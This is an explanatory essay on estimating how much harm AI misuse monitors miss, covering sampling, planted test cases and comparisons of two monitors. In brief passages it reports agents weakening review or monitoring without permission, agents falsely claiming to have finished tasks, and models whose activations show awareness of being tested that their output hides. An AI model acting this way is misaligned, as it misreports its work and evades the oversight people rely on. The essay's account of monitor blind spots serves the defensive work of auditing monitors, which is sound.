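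A second case shows how a review of old transcripts can be limited to those a model has flagged. Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The random sample included no ordinary chats, so it could not show whether Claude Sonnet 5 had missed misuse in them.

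### When the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistakes

A fraud inspector can ask for bank statements or interview a neighbour, and so get information that the fraud model didn't have. But a reviewing model often reads the same transcript as the monitor, and may have been trained on similar data. If both miss the same kinds of harm, the review is a weaker check than it seems.

Suppose 100 of a month's transcripts are harmful. The monitor catches 60 of them, and a stronger reviewing model that reads every transcript catches 80. The number that both catch depends on whether their mistakes are related.

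| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 48 | 60 |
| Caught only by the reviewer | 32 | 20 |
| Caught only by the monitor | 12 | 0 |
| Missed by both | 8 | 20 |
| Share of the reviewer's 80 that the monitor caught | 60% | 75% |

When the mistakes are unrelated, comparing the monitor with the reviewer gives the correct catch rate of 60%. When they are shared, the monitor appears to catch 75%, even though more harmful transcripts get past both models. If the company then trains its next monitor on the reviewer's verdicts, 20 harmful transcripts will be labeled "harmless" in the training data. Testing the new monitor against the same reviewer would not reveal the error.

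Language models already supply many of the labels. At Reflection AI, a language model judged every piece of every conversation by working through a fixed set of policy questions. When an answer was uncertain, the model followed more than one line of questions and labelled the piece only if they all led to the same answer. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in the test with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Both figures measure agreement with the judge on cases clear enough for it to label. Much security work is legitimate or criminal depending on who authorised it, and the judge probably left many such cases unlabelled.

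The overlap may be greatest when a model assesses itself. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's answer includes a priority score for human review. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Whatever led Claude to treat a harmful request as legitimate could also lead it to rate the conversation as safe, though this is an inference. The classifier used for comparison was also a prompted model, so the comparison might not reveal mistakes that both models make.

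Since June 2026, the method has nevertheless found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and it has helped the company improve its other classifiers. Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that a new monitor can add to the known cases. The monitor's mistakes may also spread to the other classifiers if its verdicts become their training labels.

A monitor and a reviewer should share fewer mistakes when they use different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes reading activations and classifiers reading text seemed to pick up different signals, and that combining the two could protect better than either alone.

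This difference may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that monitors which read a model's outputs and written reasoning may then catch less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a harmful plan never appears in the text, even a more capable reviewer of that text may miss it.

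Anthropic's interpretability researchers are developing monitors that read a model's internal activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training needs no labels for harm, so past flags cannot bias it the way they bias a classifier. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

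But both of these models start as copies of the one they describe, and their training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a truthful description. Someone still has to decide which descriptions indicate harm. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence.

### What a check costs the user

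A company can have a transcript read again without delaying anyone's benefits or demanding documents, so random checks are easier to justify than in welfare. But people confide private matters to AI systems, and a random check would mostly expose the conversations of users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's Clio tool is less intrusive. It groups similar conversations and gives each group a title and summary, with the data anonymised and combined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024). Analysts can see patterns of abuse in these summaries, but they are a poor substitute for labels on individual conversations.

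Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded. That share does not measure any monitor's error rate, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from unsupported regions. As with the Dutch benefits decisions, a ban can be wrong even if no one appeals it, and overturning it does not automatically correct the training data.

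### When verdicts change the monitored model

Fraud agencies can influence claimants' behaviour, but an AI company can directly retrain the system it monitors. Anthropic says that when its safeguards staff identify potentially harmful outputs, they can work with the teams that fine-tune its models on solutions such as updating reward models. A reward model scores a model's answers during training, and its scores determine which kinds of answer become more likely.

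Suppose a model produces 100 harmful outputs a month and a monitor flags 60 of them. After the model is retrained, the monitor flags 12 a month. The model may now produce only 20 harmful outputs, of which the monitor still catches 60%. Or it may still produce 100, but in forms the monitor mostly misses. The number of flags is the same either way, but in the second case a new monitor trained on those 12 outputs would learn little about the other 88.

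In August 2026, Anthropic was using a classifier to monitor some of the environments in which its models learn by trial and reward. It had modified the classifier to avoid giving the models an incentive to evade it.

### Evidence of a loop

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have published accounts of these monitors, but none of the accounts reports measuring a feedback loop. The case for expecting one rests on the structure that the monitors share with fraud models. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute says of monitoring techniques more generally that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

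The argument for a feedback loop applies most clearly to OpenAI's 2022 classifier, whose latest version helped choose the texts for the next round of labelling, although the random texts would have limited any loop. It applies much less to the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues, which learned from synthetic data. The closest match to banks that treat refused applications as confirmed fraud would be a company that used a model's verdicts on flagged transcripts as training labels, with no random sample and no independent review. The simulation by Pombal and colleagues gives some reason to expect false alarms to multiply with retraining at such a company, but a result from bank applications does not establish how quickly this would happen in an AI monitor.

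## How to measure what an AI monitor misses

In the example of the million transcripts, the monitor flagged 1,000 and reviewers confirmed 60 as harmful. Another 40 harmful transcripts were among the 999,000 that nobody checked. Suppose the company now has people read 5,000 of the unchecked transcripts at random, and they find nothing harmful.

### What a clean random sample proves

If a share p of the unflagged transcripts is harmful, the chance that all 5,000 sampled are harmless is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 5,000, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. At that rate, the 999,000 unflagged transcripts would include about 600 missed cases. Since the monitor caught 60, its miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 91% (600 of 660).

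A sample of 5,000 transcripts would contain none of the 40 missed cases about 82% of the time, so the clean result is not surprising. Reading 50,000 transcripts would find two on average. Finding two would still be consistent with roughly 5 to 144 missed cases, or a miss rate between 7% and 71%.

Random samples work much better for common failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions. In the public part of the data, it found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9% of sessions. At that rate, 5,000 random sessions would contain about 95 cases. But the researchers focused on avoiding false alarms. They had a second model try to refute each severe verdict, which cannot reveal cases that the judge missed.

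Even when 1% of cases are ones a monitor should flag, reading a few hundred random cases gives only a rough estimate of how many it misses. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They used a language model to check each conversation for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinicians then read 600 random conversations without seeing the model's results and found 6 with such signs. The model had flagged all 6, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of such conversations it catches runs from 54% to 100%.

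Ash offered crisis resources in all 6 conversations. By the rule of three, it fails to do so when needed in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so this bound would allow Ash to fail in about half of those.

Some researchers try to estimate the rate of rare failures by extrapolation. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies models that typically show no failures in 2,000 samples. Its method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to a model's outputs until failures are common enough to count, then uses those counts to estimate the original rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small tests to predict how risk grows with the number of queries. If such a forecast predicted 100 harmful transcripts a month and a monitor caught 60, the monitor's estimated miss rate would be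 40%. That estimate could be wrong if the forecast's assumptions don't hold, for example if future queries don't resemble past ones.

### Reading more transcripts near the threshold

The company can also use the monitor's scores to choose which transcripts to read. It reads a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold for a flag, and corrects for the oversampling with inverse-probability weighting. Suppose 24 of the 40 missed cases are among the 9,000 transcripts in that range.

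| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 9,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful, unknown to the company | 24 | 16 |
| Transcripts read | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each find | 3 | 495 |
| Likely finds | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated missed cases | 24 | 0 |

Reading near the threshold is a good way to find harm that the monitor almost flagged. The same 5,000 readings now turn up about 8 missed cases, where before they would probably have turned up none. These cases prove that the monitor missed at least 8 of 68 harmful transcripts, and suggest that it missed 24 of 84, or 29%. But this method is a poor way to rule out harm that the monitor scores low, and the company knows less than before about the other 990,000 transcripts. If a sample of 2,000 of them contains no harmful transcripts, the rest could still include nearly 1,500 missed cases. About one month in thirty,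 the sample would include one of the 16 harmful transcripts with low scores, which would add 495 to the estimate of missed cases.

Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for over a year to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small added constant keeps that chance above zero for every item. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. Pinterest could also calculate a filter's miss rate from these samples if the records showed which items the filter had flagged.

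Relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but weighting by its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did. Making the scores less informative widened the margins by up to 63%, though the estimates stayed right on average.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) reduce this risk in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* by dividing cases into groups, giving each group its proportional share of the checks, and using scores only to choose cases within each group. They tested this on datasets with known answers. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did better. With 100 checks on images of handwritten digits, random sampling's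 mean squared error was about nine times that of the combined method. On some other data, sampling by score alone worked better.

Reviewers' false alarms matter more as harm gets rarer. Suppose a reviewer wrongly calls one in 1,000 harmless transcripts harmful. A random sample of 5,000 would then produce about five false finds, which the company would scale up to about 1,000 missed cases. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

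true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless cases that reviewers call harmful, and r is the share of harmful cases they recognise. Because harmful cases are so rare, a tiny error in f would ruin the result, so it is safer to have other people reread each case that reviewers call harmful.

A language model could read far more transcripts than people can. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used one to count police crash reports that mention pregnancy or harm to a fetus. A text search flagged a fraction of a percent of the reports. The model answered eight questions about every flagged report and one about a random tenth of the rest, and the researchers added the two counts. If a model read a tenth of the company's unflagged transcripts and found no harm, the upper bound would fall to about 30 missed cases, or a miss rate of 33%. That bound would cover only harm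 the model can recognise.

### Planting known cases

The company could instead add 100 harmful transcripts to those the monitor reviews and count how many it flags. If it flags 80, it probably catches between 71% and 87% of such cases. If it also catches 80% of real cases, then the 60 it caught were out of 75, and it missed 15.

The true miss rate in the example is 40%. Both figures can be right if the planted cases represent only some kinds of harm. Perhaps 75 of the 100 real cases involve stolen passwords, like the planted ones, and the other 25 involve a kind of sabotage that nobody thought to plant and the monitor never catches. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tests monitors on unfamiliar kinds of failure. A guard model caught only 39% of these failures on average when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. Adding two detectors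 of unusual text raised the average to 45%.

Planted cases can test the human reviewers too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers. If each of three layers independently forwards 90% of the harmful cases it receives, only 73% reach the end. Testing one layer can therefore overstate how well the whole system works. Anthropic published its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and clarified three days later that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

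Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one then learn that it was a test. In the American programme, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

One reason to plant threats is that people overlook things they rarely see. Searchers detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In a random sample of transcripts, far fewer than 2% are harmful. If reviewers overlook half of the harmful ones, the upper bound from the clean sample of 5,000 doubles to about 1,200. Planted cases could measure the share that reviewers miss, but they also make harm more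 common, so reviewers may do better during the test than they normally would.

### Comparing two monitors

Biologists estimate the size of a wild population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch carry marks. The same arithmetic can estimate how many harmful transcripts escape two monitors that score the same transcripts. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 of the first monitor's flags and 50 of the second's, with 40 transcripts in common. The first monitor caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all harmful transcripts, there are 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 in total. The two monitors found 70 between them, so 5 escaped both.

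*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) lists independence among the conditions for this estimate. The second monitor must be no more likely to catch a case that the first caught than any other case. Two monitors trained on the same labels will probably fail this condition, because they learn to recognise the same kinds of harm. If there are 100 harmful transcripts, independent monitors would have about 30 cases in common. The 10 extra shared cases lower the estimate to 75.

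The company can calculate how much such dependence would matter. The estimate of 5 cases missed by both monitors is the 20 that only the first caught times the 10 that only the second caught, divided by the 40 that both caught. To allow for dependence, the company can multiply that estimate by an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that the second monitor's odds of catching a case are twice as high when the first caught it as when the first missed it. The total is 80 cases with a ratio of 2 and 100 with a ratio of 6, but the company can't tell from the overlap which ratio is right.

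*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, rejects the method for content moderation. It argues that audits and appeals overlap too much, because obviously wrong removals of posts are more likely both to fail an audit and to be appealed.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one language test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one. Some items may simply be hard, which also makes the two-monitor estimate fail.

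*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the benefit of comparing different kinds of evidence on a related problem. Theodoro replayed AI agents' sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that relay their logs, then estimated how many actions no source had recorded. When the estimate compared the logs with the system's final state, its 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 planned runs because of technical faults.) When it compared two logs damaged by the same outages, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs. The wrong ranges were typically only about four actions wide, although the estimates were too low by 54 actions on average.

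An AI company could similarly compare a monitor that reads what an agent wrote with a check of what the agent changed. Two methods that both read the transcript can also catch different failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared detectors of "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. When each flagged 10% of the benchmark's transcripts, a detector based on the transcript's structure caught 72% of the false successes and the best language-model judge caught 13%. Each caught some that the other missed. But their scores were moderately correlated, so the simple formula would probably underestimate the total here too.

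### Reports from users and incidents

People outside the company may notice harm that its monitors missed. Suppose a monitor caught 60 harmful transcripts, and users and affected businesses report 20 more that it passed, all of which reviewers confirm as harmful. The monitor missed 20 of the 80 known cases, so its miss rate is at least 25%. Agarwal and colleagues show that this bound holds no matter who chooses to report, because unreported misses can only raise the true rate.

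The count must include every harmful case the company caught in the same period under the same rules, and it must include each reported case only once. Some confirmations may also be wrong. If only 15 of the 20 reports were genuine, the minimum miss rate would fall to 20%.

A lack of user reports doesn't show that a monitor is catching misuse, since a user who wanted help with a cyberattack is unlikely to complain about getting it. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to content that broke the platform's rules.

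The company can also find misses by checking whether its monitor flagged the transcripts of known incidents. But related incidents aren't a broad test. Anthropic found four incidents in its search of old transcripts, and all of them occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A monitor that missed all four might have a single weakness.

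### Records that make later correction possible

A verdict of "harmful" has a different meaning in an estimate depending on how the transcript reached the reviewer. With the sampling plan above, the company's records might look like this:

| Transcript | Reason for review | Chance of review | Reviewer | Score shown? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor's flag | 100% | Analyst 1 | Yes | Harmful |
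| B | Draw near the threshold | 33% | Analyst 2 | No | Harmful |
| C | Draw from the rest | 0.2% | Model, version 3 | No | Harmless |
| D | User report | Unknown | Analyst 1 | No | Harmful |

Transcript A represents only itself, B represents three transcripts and C represents 495. D proves that the monitor missed a case, but nobody can say how many others it represents. If the company kept only the verdicts, it could not recover these weights later.

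If the company records who reviewed each case, it can find and recheck the work of a reviewer who turns out to be too strict or too lenient. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides its model's scores from reviewers. A company that shows them can at least compare verdicts made with and without the scores, provided it records who saw them.

Pinterest also stores the versions of the prompt, the policy and the labelling model behind each verdict. An AI company would also need to store the monitor's version and its score at the time, since a retrained monitor will score the same transcript differently. The company should also mark planted cases. Otherwise they will inflate its count of real harm, and if they enter the training data, the next test will partly measure whether the monitor has learned to recognise planted cases.

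Turning off a filter can also mean losing the record of what it flags. When Anthropic exempted contractors' chats from its biological weapons filters, the same setting turned off logging, according to The Next Web. Flagged chats were "not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so the company later had to search the raw transcripts.

### Review time and privacy

Reading 5,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes more than 800 hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* estimates that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%. At that pace, reading 5,000 would take about two years.

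Limited capacity can also change what counts as suspicious. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians any conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of four runs and Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. That produced 276 cases from 10,000 conversations, more than the clinicians could keep up with. For the December batch, the team required three flags out of four, and the number fell to 68. The September reviews gave some support for this change, since none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags proved to involve an at-risk user who got no crisis resources.

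Language models make larger samples affordable. Pinterest uses them to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas, at about 5% of the cost of human review. People still check a random sample of the labels.

Privacy is harder to protect in conversations than in Pinterest's posts. Stamatis and colleagues used only conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research. This respects users' wishes, but volunteers may differ from other users, and someone planning a crime seems especially unlikely to volunteer. Testing a monitor on planted cases doesn't require anyone to read a real user's conversation. Comparing two monitors requires reading only the conversations that at least one of them flagged, while the random sample requires reading 5,000 that the monitor never flagged.

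Deleting transcripts after review protects users too, but it means a better monitor can't check them later. The company could still keep each verdict, the reason for it, and the probability that the transcript was selected for review. With these records, it could reweight the old findings but not correct a wrong verdict.
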